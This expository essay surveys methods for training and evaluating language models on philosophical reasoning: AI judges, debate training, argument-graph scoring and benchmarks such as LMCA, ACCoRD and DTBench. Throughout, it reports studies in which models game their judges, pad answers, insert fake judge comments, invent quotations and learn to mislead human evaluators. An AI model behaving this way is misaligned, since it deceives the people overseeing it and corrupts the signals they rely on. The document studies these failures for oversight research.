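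The correctness score should discourage this, but a model can raise its score by adding claims nobody would dispute. A critique with one true claim and one false claim of equal weight scores 0.5, and adding six safe claims of the same weight would raise that to 0.875. The dead weight score would penalize clearly irrelevant remarks but not long-winded explanations. How much the overall score deters padding depends on how heavily the judge has learned to penalize it.

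### Whether a judge narrows a model to its own views

*The best model for philosophy and conceptual research may be an intermediate*, an essay about which stage of training produces the best philosopher, objects to training a model against an AI judge of philosophical quality. It argues that this pulls the model toward what the judge already believes and so narrows the range of ideas the model produces. The essay offers no experimental evidence for this claim.

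Grading arguments instead of conclusions partly solves the problem, since LMCA's raters could agree about a critique's strength while disagreeing about its conclusion. It fails when the score depends on intuition. For example, Emery Cooper gave the critique about the two people without legs 0.35 overall, and Oesterheld gave it 0.78. A model trained with a grader that copied her judgement would learn to avoid such examples, while one trained with a grader that copied his would learn to use them. Neither model would reason better than the other, and both would lose some of the variety that comes from philosophers disagreeing.

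The measured evidence of narrowing is mostly about style. When Ye and Benton trained long enough on the expert's own scores, the outputs lost their variety, and they had to stop training early by hand. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues found that 86% of the stylistic features they tracked shifted in the same direction whichever of the five ethical theories the model was arguing from. Kantian vocabulary became rarer even when the model was arguing as a Kantian. But the researchers assigned the theories, so the experiment could not show whether the model would have settled on the theory the judge favoured. The essay notes that the usual measures of variety count words and phrases, so they may not distinguish a model with fewer ideas from one with fewer ways of expressing them.

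Using people as judges might avoid the beliefs of a particular AI model, but people have biases of their own. The best-known study, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), reported that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) with imperfect rewards made models better at convincing human evaluators without making their answers or programs more correct. In a control experiment that rewarded only correct answers, or only programs that passed every test, correctness rose, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the question-answering task, the control model's explanations were often too unconvincing for people to decide whether its answers were right.

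The main result is less certain than its frequent citation suggests. The questions were about long stories, but the model being trained saw only a short opening passage of each, usually too little to find the answer. The reward model saw none of the story. When other researchers repeated one of the experiments with a newer model and gave both it and the reward model the full text, correctness rose along with the reward. The original team replied that people checking answers often don't have time to read the source.

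The dispute matters for conceptual questions because it suggests that models learn to persuade when the judge cannot check the answer. A judge of critiques can read the whole position, which helps it notice misquotations and irrelevant points, but it could not learn from any further text whether a person born without legs is unfree.

### Evidence for the remedies

Trainers can use a stronger judge or several judges. Mahmoud and colleagues provide good evidence for using a stronger judge, since theirs gave about a seventh as many mistaken rewards. The evidence for using several judges is weaker. The weak and strong judges made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions, so judges on a panel may make the same mistakes. All three checkers also favoured the padded answers when using a faulty rubric. Ye and Benton averaged the scores from three grading prompts, but all three ran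 on the same model, and the method achieved only about 35% of the possible gain. None of these experiments trained a model against judges from different companies, which would be a more useful test.

Penalties for length or unclear writing are hard to get right. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues subtracted points from answers that were longer than the others in the same group of eight. This removed nearly all of the reward for being the longest in the group, yet the average answer grew from 780 to 1,078 words. If all eight answers grow together, none is longer than the rest, so none loses points. A fixed limit would avoid this problem. LMCA's clarity and dead weight scores could also serve as penalties, but nobody has tested them that way. In Mahmoud and colleagues' study, the rubric items about avoiding faults had little weight, and the model met slightly fewer of them after training (49.6%,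 down from 51.6%).

Others have tried to make the rubric harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out random checklist items at each update, so the model cannot rely on satisfying any one item. Removing 30% to 50% of the items worked best. According to a stronger judge not used in training, this improved answers by up to 3% on a set of hard medical questions and up to 7% on research questions. These gains are modest, and the judge was again a model. *RubricArmor* (2026) simulates reward hacking before training starts and revises the rubric to catch the faults this exposes. Trainers can also make part of the reward depend on an opponent's replies, as in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026).

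It also helps to know when to stop training. Ye and Benton found the damage difficult to reverse once a model had learned to exploit its judge. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning sign that needs no outside judge. The model writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and they then measure how probable those answers are under the same model without the rubric. The gap between the probabilities with and without the rubric should close as the model learns what the rubric asks for. In all four training runs, the gap closely tracked the checkers' scores and was smallest within 100 updates of their peak, whereas the reward peaked at or near the end of training. But this measure would also be misleading if the rubric left something out.

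Retraining the judge on fresh expert feedback is the best-supported approach. *Unified Post-Training via On-Policy-Trained Language Model as a Reward Model* also reports better results when the judge learns from the current outputs of the model it grades. In Ye and Benton's version, the expert graded new research plans every 250 updates, and the judge learned to reproduce the expert's written reasoning and scores. Haiku then made the full 18-point gain with about a tenth as many expert gradings. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice. The expert was Opus, so the result shows that Haiku learned to write plans that a stronger model rates highly.

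The expert's written reasoning was essential. In the short-story task, Ye and Benton also trained a judge on the expert's scores alone, using the same amount of data as for their most successful judge. The model learned to exploit this judge within 200 updates, and did so again after every retraining. A judge trained only on the expert's comments did as well as one trained on both comments and scores. The Qwen judge also learned from scores alone, so it may be open to the same exploitation.

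The amount of expert work is also a problem. The less demanding of the two successful schedules for the research plans began with 3,000 graded plans and added 1,500 at each retraining. That is more than all the ratings in LMCA. At ten minutes each, 3,000 ratings would take 500 hours, not counting the time to write down the reasons for them.

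## Training models by debate

A fixed judge makes the same mistakes every time, and the expert feedback that would correct them is expensive. Debate is meant to get some of that correction from a second copy of the model. The two copies argue before a judge, and the one the judge picks gets the reward. If one copy writes something empty that the judge would have overrated, the other can win by explaining what is wrong with it.

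### How the game works

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems on tasks too complicated for them to judge directly. Two AI debaters see a question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a person decides which debater gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum. After training, the model can answer questions without an opponent.

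The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, honest answers win more often than dishonest ones, so training makes honest answers more common.

Suppose two copies of the model, Alice and Bob, debate whether approval voting lets people vote honestly without thinking tactically. Alice says it does, because nobody has to abandon a favourite to support a second choice. Bob says it doesn't, and gives LMCA's example of a voter who likes two candidates and hates a third. If the third is sure to lose, she should approve only her favourite. Alice replies that this vote is still honest. Bob points out that Alice also said voters needn't think tactically, and this voter has to estimate the third candidate's chances to decide how to vote.

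The debate has narrowed to whether the voter's best ballot depends on the chances of the candidate she hates. The judge can settle this by considering two cases. If the hated candidate might win, approving both of the others helps prevent that. If the hated candidate can't win, approving both gives up her chance to choose between them. Her best ballot differs between the two cases, so Bob wins the debate.

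When the judge is a model, trainers can ask it several times. If it picks Bob six times out of eight, Bob's reward is 0.75 and Alice's is 0.25. Both copies share parameters, so the update should make the model slightly better at finding flaws like this one and slightly less likely to make claims like Alice's.

### What the theory assumes

Irving and colleagues supported the idea with a result from complexity theory, which studies how much work different problems take. They replaced the human judge with a computer program, *H*, whose running time grows only moderately with the length of its input. On its own, *H* can answer only fairly easy questions. If a powerful model supplies an answer *x*, *H* only has to check it, which lets the two of them solve harder problems. An opponent adds another condition, because Alice's answer to a question *q* now has to survive every reply *y* that Bob could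 make:

∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1

In words, there is some *x* such that *H* accepts *x* whatever *y* is. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". If longer questions are allowed longer debates, perfect debaters can settle any problem in the class PSPACE, which contains the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

Counting prime numbers shows how a weak judge can get so far. Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 primes below 100, when there are 25. She has to split her total, so she says 15 are below 50 and 11 are from 50 to 99. The true figures are 15 and 10, so Bob disputes the upper half. Alice splits that into 6 from 50 to 74 and 5 from 75 to 99, and Bob disputes the 5, because there are only 4. After a few more splits, Alice has to defend a claim about a single number, such as that 91 is prime. The judge divides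 91 by 7 and gets 13, so the claim is false. For primes below a million, about 20 splits would be enough, and the judge would still check only one number.

The theorem assumes that the debaters play perfectly, so Bob always knows which half is wrong. Irving and colleagues describe the theorem as an analogy and do not expect real training to produce perfect play. The original version of debate could also require an honest debater to simulate an exponential number of steps. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents rules under which an honest debater can win using a polynomial number of steps, even against a dishonest opponent who uses exponentially many.

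Above all, the theorem assumes that the judge gets the last disputed step right. That step is a division in the case of primes, but on many conceptual questions it is an intuition. Suppose Alice defends the position from LMCA that only interference by other people can reduce freedom. Bob objects that a hiker trapped in a cave by a rockfall surely isn't free to leave. Alice answers that the hiker is free to leave but unable to. They agree about everything that happened in the cave and disagree only about whether the word "free" fits the hiker. The judge will pick Bob or Alice depending on whether it seems natural to call the hiker unfree.

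The theorem still holds in this case, because it defines the correct answer as whatever follows from *H*. But if *H* contains the judge's intuitions, perfect debaters work out what those intuitions imply, and training rewards the model for matching them. LMCA's raters still disagreed about a similar example, the two people without legs, after discussing it, so two careful judges could train a model in opposite directions. The debate would still be useful, because it would show what the disagreement depends on, and a debater who relied on a bad argument would lose.

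Irving and colleagues suggest that judges should also reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that it is justified. For example, Alice could say that the question depends on an intuition about which reasonable people differ, and Bob would have to show otherwise. Irving and colleagues warn that debate becomes useless if the best strategy is always to argue that nobody can know. This would often be easy to argue on philosophical questions.

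Debate also follows a single line of argument, while the case for a moral theory usually rests on many considerations together. Irving and colleagues propose that one debater summarise all the evidence and the other challenge any part of the summary. This works when the considerations combine in a simple way, such as by addition, but Irving and colleagues are unsure whether it works in general. They also acknowledge that people tend to judge arguments by what they already believe, and that someone could accept debate for telling cats from dogs in photographs and still doubt it for complex moral questions.

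### Experiments on questions with known answers

Researchers have mostly tested debate on questions with an answer key, so that they can tell when the judge is wrong. In the 2018 experiment, two programs argued about which handwritten digit an image showed, and one of them had to lie. The judge saw only the pixels that the debaters revealed. It identified 59.4% of the digits when shown six random pixels. When the debaters chose the six pixels and had to commit to their digits at the start, the honest one won 88.9% of the time.

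Khan and colleagues ran the best-known experiment with language models in 2024. Two models that had read a story argued for different answers to a question about it, and a judge who had not read the story chose between them. The models could quote the story, and a program checked that the quotations were real. Model judges picked the right answer 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without help. Another common baseline is consultancy, in which a single model argues unopposed for an answer that has a 50% chance of being wrong. *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes consultancy as a stand-in for training on human feedback.

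Khan and colleagues made their debaters more persuasive mainly by picking the best of several attempts. Earlier efforts to train debaters had not clearly made judges more accurate, but *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported the first success, on the same kind of reading task that Khan and colleagues used. Training debaters against copies of themselves raised the judge's accuracy by about 4 percentage points, while training consultants to persuade the judge did not produce a similar gain.

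In these reading experiments, the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. Debate helped less when the judge could read the story too, which suggests that some of the benefit came from the debaters finding the right passage. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) therefore tested judges that could see everything the debaters saw. A strong model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, a second copy of it agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the baseline, the solver defended its solution alone. The judge's score was macro-F1, which averages how well it recognises correct solutions and how well it recognises wrong ones, so a judge that always says "correct" scores badly.

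| Debater | Judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 |

Debate helped when the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the two pairings that did not benefit, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion without testing it. This explanation is plausible but not established, since the study covered only five pairings. Most of the gain came from judges rejecting wrong solutions they would otherwise have accepted. Rebuttals made no measurable difference, so a single independent critique was nearly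 as good as a whole debate. The revised version of the study, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, adds mathematics and describes the condition for debate to help as a minimum level of judge ability.

Whether the judge is a human or a weaker AI model may matter too. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found a difference between them in debates where debaters had to defend an assigned statement for three rounds and could not concede.

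None of these 2026 experiments trained the debaters. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, approximated training by generating 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, then calculating what would happen if the model submitted the solution the judge liked best out of several. On programming problems, choosing from more solutions made the model win more often but answer correctly less often. Adding a critic removed this problem. Also selecting the most convincing critiques made no measurable difference, but the experiment covered only 28 questions and its estimates were too noisy to detect a small benefit.

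In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Google DeepMind researchers trained a model comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve competition-style mathematics problems. They used reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), with another model as the judge. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about two thirds of the problems itself and did not change during training. In the baseline, the judge read the solution and voted eight times on whether the final answer was right, and the reward was the share of favourable votes. In the debate version, another copy of the trained model wrote a critique of the solution before the judge voted, and the critic's reward was the share of votes against the answer.

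| How the solver earned its reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Known correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key. The researchers consider it more important that accuracy stayed near its peak. In the baseline, accuracy fell as training continued because the solver learned to insert fake comments from the judge or the critic. By 30% of the way through training, it did this about 90% of the time. Without an answer key, trainers could not see when accuracy peaked, so they would not know when to stop.

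These benefits depended on a word limit for critiques. Without one, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and soon won on almost every problem. The researchers think that fooling the judge is the default result of debate training unless the rules restrict the players. Even with the limit, the critic rarely conceded by late in training. The researchers had instructed it to confirm correct solutions but rewarded it only for votes against the solver. When they weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning, the critic invented quotations and the judge believed them. Letting the solver reply brought its accuracy nearly back to the level reached with the stronger judge.

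The two studies seem to disagree about whether the critic needs training. Arcadia Alignment found a fixed critic sufficient, while in DeepMind's preliminary tests fixed critics did no better than having no critic. The difference may come from their methods, since choosing among 50 solutions gives a model far less opportunity to find a critic's blind spots than a full training run does.

### Why the results may not carry over

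The DeepMind researchers say their most critical open question is whether debate's benefits transfer to questions without verifiable answers. In mathematics, a judge who hears that a step is wrong can redo the step. The trained critic's other tactic was to complain about ambiguous wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers, which sometimes won a few votes but rarely a majority. In philosophy, an ambiguity can be a serious objection, and LMCA's raters have to judge how much it matters, so a judge would find it much harder to dismiss such a complaint.

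A critic that always attacks may also do more harm in philosophy than in mathematics. A correct solution to a mathematics problem has no fatal flaw, but almost every substantial philosophical position faces some serious objection. If the critic can always raise one, the solver's reward depends more on how well it handles objections than on whether it chose the better position. Irving and colleagues' version avoids part of this problem by letting both debaters give the same answer.

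Whether debate helps seems to depend on whether the critic is better than the judge, which trainers would also struggle to check on conceptual questions. On code, they can compare each model's verdicts with the test results. The closest substitute for conceptual questions might be to compare the two models' ranking errors on LMCA, but this would only show which model's ratings of critiques are closer to the experts'.

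*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) held debates on subjective questions. The researchers first recorded which position a model favoured, then compared its debates for and against that position. Models were more persuasive when they argued for what they already believed. When the researchers described a judge whose views conflicted with the model's, the model tended to choose the judge's side. Both results are a concern for training because the verdict could confirm an opinion that the model or the judge already held. If two copies of one model debate, the copy arguing for the model's existing opinion has an advantage. If the copies can choose sides, they may choose whichever one the judge prefers.

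The judge's own biases add to this. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) had models write debate turns that kept the evidence and conclusion fixed but changed the style in which they were connected. A judge who reacts to these changes is responding to something other than the argument's content.

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl (2025) sets out four claims that someone would have to support to rely on debate training for an AI that does research inside an AI company. These are that the AI has become good at debate, that being good at debate implies being mostly honest, that the AI stays honest once in use, and that its work can tolerate some errors. The mathematics results are relevant mainly to the first two claims. The second is the hardest to support for philosophy, because there is no answer key to show when a winning debater misled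 the judge.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In the debate about primes, Bob could always tell which half of Alice's count was wrong. Suppose he knew that her total was too high but couldn't count the primes in either half. He would have to guess which half to dispute, and if he guessed wrong, Alice would win because her claim about that half was true.

In the problem of obfuscated arguments, a dishonest debater, Alice, makes a long argument for a false conclusion, and neither she nor her opponent, Bob, can locate the flaw. If one step in a hundred is faulty and Bob picks a step at random for the judge to check, he will pick a sound one 99% of the time. The judge will then find nothing wrong and side with Alice. Zeno's argument that Achilles could never overtake a tortoise with a head start is a milder example of the problem. People could see that the conclusion was false long before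 they could agree on which step was mistaken.

In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate as a solution. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability of being true, instead of having to find the faulty one. Alice then picks a claim whose probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues about that claim.

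Bob can now express doubt about Alice's argument without knowing which step is wrong. If he gives each of a hundred independent steps a 99% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so Alice has not established her conclusion. To beat him, she has to show that 99% is too low for some particular step, and she can't easily do that if she doesn't know which steps are sound.

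The guarantee holds only if the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities don't change the conclusion much. The hundred-step argument is unstable. If each step has a 99.9% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is about 90%, but if each has a 99% chance, it is about 37%. The verdict therefore depends on telling 99% from 99.9%, and conceptual arguments rarely allow such precision, as the vague middle of LMCA's strength scale shows. Short arguments are safer because small errors in the probabilities accumulate less.

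In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou ran the first full test of prover-estimator debate with reinforcement learning, using reasoning tasks with long texts and checkable answers. They carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions but report that the incentives were still misaligned.

LMCA's clarity score offers a partial defence. If a judge trained on the ratings by Cooper and colleagues scored each turn of a debate, a debater would lose reward for being vague even when the opponent couldn't say what was wrong. But the score does not penalise length or difficulty, so a debater could still hide a faulty step in an argument of a hundred clear steps. A word limit would rule out such a long argument, but the DeepMind researchers note that their limit also stopped critics from fully explaining subtle errors.

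### Scoring a debate as a graph

Trainers could calculate the winner of a debate from its structure instead of asking a judge. Researchers in computational argumentation draw a debate as a graph, with a point for each argument and arrows showing which arguments attack or support others. A fixed rule then gives every argument a score between 0 and 1. The rule needs no answer key, because an argument's score depends only on its starting weight and the arguments that attack or support it.

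One such rule is QuAD (Quantitative Argumentation Debate), which *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues, 2025) used to test language models. Each argument has a starting weight *w*, and each of its attackers and supporters has its own score *s*. If the argument has only attackers, its score is *w* multiplied by (1 − *s*) for each attacker. If it has only supporters, its score is 1 minus the product of (1 − *w*) and (1 − *s*) for each supporter. If it has both, its score is the average of the two results. An argument with neither keeps its starting weight.

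The approval voting debate has three arguments if each gets one turn: Alice's claim, Bob's example of the tactical voter, and Alice's reply that the vote is still honest. If all three have a starting weight of 0.5, the scores are:

- Alice's reply: 0.5, because nothing attacks it
- Bob's example: 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25
- Alice's claim: 0.5 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.375

Without Alice's reply, Bob's example would keep its 0.5 and her claim would drop to 0.25. The reply recovers half of the loss, so her claim ends up ahead of Bob's example. But this verdict seems wrong, because Bob had a good answer to the reply, and the rule gave that weak reply as much weight as a strong objection.

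Better starting weights would help. If a judge gave Alice's claim 0.5, Bob's example 0.9 and Alice's reply 0.2, Bob's example would score 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and Alice's claim 0.5 × 0.28 = 0.14. The verdict would again depend on the judge, but the judge would only have to rate single arguments. Equal weights would also make the rule a poor reward for training. Three worthless, unanswered objections would reduce a claim's score to 0.5 × 0.5³, or about 0.06, so a model would learn to raise as many objections as it could.

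Sanayei and colleagues gave four models, most of them from 2024, the text of 19 online debates and the three acts of the jury play *Twelve Angry Men*. The models saw the arguments in order, without any arrows, and ranked them from strongest to weakest. The researchers compared these rankings with QuAD's using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. With a plain prompt, the average correlation was 0.11 on both sets. With a few worked examples that spelled out the attacks and supports, it rose to 0.46 on the online debates and 0.35 on the play. The models matched QuAD less closely on the longer acts. They may have relied partly on the natural order of the conversation, since the one model retested with the arguments shuffled generally did worse.

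These models are old, and newer ones might match the rule better. A low correlation also doesn't necessarily mean that a model judged badly. Every argument started at 0.5, so a model that gave less weight to a silly argument would have been right to depart from QuAD's ranking.

In *Elements of Computational Philosophy, Vol. I*, Bricman, Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues made an early attempt to train a model with a score of this kind. Their scoring method, ArgRank, puts every statement from every debater into one graph. For each ordered pair of statements, a language model specialised in detecting implications and contradictions estimates how far one supports the other, from 0 for a full attack to 1 for full support. ArgRank then applies PageRank, the method Google originally used to rank web pages. Just as a page ranks highly if other highly ranked pages link to it, a statement scores highly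 if other high-scoring statements support it. Each debater's score is the average of their statements' scores.

Bricman and colleagues then fine-tuned a language model, DebateGPT, by having it debate itself and rewarding it for good ArgRank results. They trained it mostly on synthetic data and hoped the method might eventually take a model's reasoning beyond human level.

ArgRank measures how well a debater's statements hold together. Bricman and colleagues chose this measure because, in a debate without agreed starting points, a debater could otherwise win just by contradicting everything. But false statements can support one another just as well as true ones. A model could raise its score by making the same point in several ways, since each version would support the others. ArgRank also relies on the implication model, which learned from human labels on pairs of sentences and may miss contradictions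 that take several steps of argument to see. Bricman and colleagues found both fundamental problems and room for improvement when they tested the technical side of their project.

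## Telling whether a model's reasoning has improved

Without an answer key, researchers can compare a model's judgements with those of experts, check whether its answers contradict each other, or test it on related questions with checkable answers. The Redwood team has built a test of each kind and combined them in the Conceptual Reasoning Index (CRI). All three scores can rise without any improvement in reasoning, and a model that judged arguments better than the experts might lose points for it.

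### Agreement with experts

The LMCA score is based on correlation, so a model gets 100 if its ratings rise and fall exactly in step with the experts' average. Cooper and colleagues expect the best possible judge to get only about 85. Epoch AI notes that they estimated this from how closely the raters agreed on their shared set of about 50 critiques.

A simplified calculation shows where such a ceiling comes from. Suppose that each expert rating is the critique's true quality plus a random error, such as a missed reading or a careless estimate. A judge who knew the true quality could still not predict the errors, so its correlation with the ratings would be

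√(variance of quality / variance of ratings).

If the ceiling is 0.85, then 0.85², or about 72%, of the variation in the ratings reflects quality and the other 28% is error. Two experts with independent errors of this size would have a correlation of only 0.72 with each other. Averaging the ratings of two such experts for each critique would halve the error variance and raise the ceiling to √(72/86), or about 0.92. More than half of LMCA's critiques have only one rating.

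Cooper and colleagues calculated a similar limit for the rating loss, where lower is better. They used the average of everyone's scores after discussion as an approximation of the truth. A judge that gave exactly those scores would have a loss of 0.126 against Emery Cooper's first ratings, while GPT-5 had 0.206. So a judge as good as six people after hours of discussion would still have seemed to make more than half as much error as GPT-5. The limit fell to 0.079 against the ratings that Emery Cooper had rechecked, so more careful ratings leave more room to see a model improve.

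All this assumes that the experts' errors are random. If they also share a leaning, such as a soft spot for thought experiments, they will agree with each other about the leaning too, and their agreement cannot reveal it. Suppose that quality accounts for 60% of the variation in the ratings, a shared leaning for 12% and random error for 28%. Three imaginary judges would then get these scores:

| What the judge reproduces | LMCA score |
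|---|---|
| Quality only | 77 |
| Quality and the experts' shared leaning | 85 |
| Quality, the shared leaning and the experts' random errors | 100 |

If the raters share a leaning, the judge with the best judgement gets the lowest score. If they don't, a model better than its raters would get about 85, and the score would not distinguish it from a model that was only very good at predicting them. A score well above 85 would be suspicious, because a judge should not be able to predict an expert's random mistakes from the text. The model might have seen the ratings or learned the habits of Emery Cooper, the main rater.

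To test whether a model had overtaken its raters, researchers could collect the critiques on which its scores differed most from the expert's. Other experts would then choose between the two scores for each critique without knowing which was the model's. If they chose the model's score for 60 critiques out of 100, that would be two standard errors above an even split. The leading models had probably not overtaken their raters in 2025, since their opinions helped Emery Cooper much less than rechecking her own work did.

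### Consistency

The second test, ACCoRD (Assessment of Consistency in Conceptual Reasoning Domains), does not need expert ratings. Cooper and colleagues ask separate copies of a model for probabilities or preference orderings on related conceptual questions, then check whether the answers satisfy consistency constraints. Models generated close to 14,000 constraints of 18 types, which an automated pipeline checked. The team then checked and approved 567 by hand, and only those count towards the CRI.

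One constraint is that a claim must be at least as probable as the same claim with something added:

P(A) ≥ P(A and B)

Suppose that A is "some AI system will be conscious by 2050" and B is "most philosophers will think that some AI system is conscious by 2050". One copy of the model gives A a probability of 0.30. Another copy, which has not seen that answer, gives "A and B" a probability of 0.45. Since A can be true either with B or without it, P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B). The two answers therefore imply that P(A and not B) is −0.15, which is impossible.

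Anyone who bet at these odds would be sure to lose money. They would pay 45 cents for a ticket worth $1 if A and B are both true, and sell for 30 cents a ticket worth $1 if A is true, leaving them 15 cents down. If both claims are true, the two payouts cancel out. If only A is true, they owe another dollar. They lose at least 15 cents in every case, whatever the truth about conscious machines.

But a model that answers 0.5 to everything also passes this constraint, because 0.5 ≥ 0.5. It would also pass the requirement that P(A) and P(not A) add up to 1. It would fail the requirement that P(A and B) and P(A and not B) add up to P(A), since 0.5 + 0.5 is not 0.5, so a varied set of constraints can catch this model. Even a varied set cannot catch a model whose probabilities are consistent but wrong, such as one that is 95% sure that rocks are conscious and has adjusted its other probabilities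 to match. Similarly, a model asked for preference orderings could rank the options alphabetically and never contradict itself.

Cooper and colleagues draw conclusions only when a model fails consistency tests. They argue that if a model contradicts itself on a set of questions, people should not trust its reasoning about them by default, and that a model that is generally inconsistent on conceptual issues probably reasons poorly about them. Passing the tests is much weaker evidence that a model reasons well. The small Gemma model that De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained on its own preferences became far more consistent, but its moral judgement stayed about the same. Developers can also automate consistency checks and use them as a reward, so a higher ACCoRD score is little evidence of better reasoning if the model was trained on similar constraints.

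*LogiConBench* (2026), an independent test of whether models keep their statements consistent under logical rules, reports that the best models had passed 95% accuracy on earlier, simpler tests of this kind. It generates new combinations of rules to make the task harder. On ACCoRD, the best models were still well below the maximum score in August 2026. This may mean that models find it harder to stay consistent about consciousness or ethics than about abstract logic, but the tests differ in too many ways to be sure.

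*Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us* (Clay, 2026) describes Pensatura, a prototype that coordinates AI tasks to research a philosophical question, develop arguments and examine objections. It records each argument's premises and an explicit claim about how they support the conclusion, and it uses the proof assistant Lean to check the arguments that have a formal version. Like Betz's logic checks, the Lean checks could show that a system makes fewer logical errors than it used to, but not that its premises have become more believable.

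### Neighbouring questions that have answers

The team's third kind of test uses decision theory, which has both open questions and questions with definite answers. Newcomb's problem is the standard example. A very reliable predictor has put $1,000 in an open box and either $1 million or nothing in a closed one. A player may take the closed box alone or both boxes. The predictor put the million in the closed box only if it expected the player to take that box alone.

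Evidential decision theory recommends whichever act would be the best evidence of a good outcome. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, a player who takes one box expects 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. A player who takes both expects 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000, so the theory recommends taking one box. Causal decision theory evaluates an act only by what it would cause. The money is already in place, so taking both boxes yields $1,000 more whatever the closed box contains.

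One can therefore calculate what each theory recommends, but philosophers have argued for more than 50 years about the conceptual question of which theory is correct.

DTBench (Decision Theory Benchmark) contains 407 multiple-choice questions that have right answers, about situations in which something predicts a model's behaviour or the model interacts with copies of itself. Caspar Oesterheld wrote most of them and Emery Cooper checked them all. Another 130 questions are about a model's attitudes, such as whether it recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem, and according to Epoch AI these do not count towards the score. Random guessing scores 40%. Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model from 2026, scores 98%, missing about eight questions.

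That shows a real ability, because a model that confused the two theories could not tell whether an objection to either one succeeds, and its opinion about which is better would be unreliable. The same evidence also shows that the model can follow a complicated situation it has probably not seen before, since most of the questions are original.

A high DTBench score does not show that a model can choose well between the theories. Decision theorists who would get nearly every DTBench question right still disagree about Newcomb's problem, so the test does not measure what separates them. Fable 5 was Anthropic's best model on many outside tests in August 2026 and almost perfect on DTBench, yet Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had a higher CRI.

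Training can also change a model's opinions with little effect on its abilities. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained four open models to be cautious with money and other resources, for example to prefer a guaranteed $40 to a coin flip for $100. None of the training was about Newcomb's problem. Afterwards, all four models agreed somewhat less often with evidential decision theory on DTBench's attitude questions, and three agreed more often with causal decision theory, while their scores on tests of general knowledge barely changed. If training in caution can change a model's stated opinions on an open question as a side effect, then a change of opinion after training in philosophy is not a sign that the model's reasoning has improved.

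### The combined index

The CRI gives LMCA 60% of the weight and the other two tests 20% each. On each scale, 0 corresponds to random guessing. A perfect model should get close to 100 on ACCoRD and DTBench but only about 85 on LMCA, so the ceiling for the index is

0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 51 + 20 + 20 = 91.

This figure is only as accurate as the estimate for LMCA, which is based on about 50 critiques. If the true limit for LMCA were 80, the ceiling for the index would be 88, and if it were 90, the ceiling would be 94.

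Claude Opus 5 had the highest CRI, at 73.6 ± 2.1 (margin of error), in results from 10 August 2026. The Redwood team updates its public leaderboard as companies release new models, so the highest score may have changed since.

Models with the same CRI can differ a good deal in how well they judge arguments. If Opus 5 did about as well on DTBench as Fable 5, that test supplied roughly 19.4 of Opus 5's 73.6 points, leaving 54.2 for LMCA and ACCoRD together. A model with 70 on LMCA and 61 on ACCoRD would get that total, and so would a model with 60 and 91. The first would judge arguments better, though it would contradict itself more. A developer could add 5 points to a model's CRI by raising its ACCoRD score by 25, without improving its judgement of arguments. Further progress on DTBench would barely change the CRI, since going from 98% to 100% would add less than one point.

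Scores had risen roughly linearly since late 2024 and had not flattened by August 2026. The team's trend line follows each company's most capable model at the time of its release. No developer has been reported to have trained these models on the CRI tests, so the rise mostly seems to reflect general progress. This makes it harder to credit any particular training method. If a company adds some philosophy training to its next model and the CRI score rises, the score might have risen just as much without that training. Measuring the training's effect requires comparing two versions of the same model, one with the training and one without.

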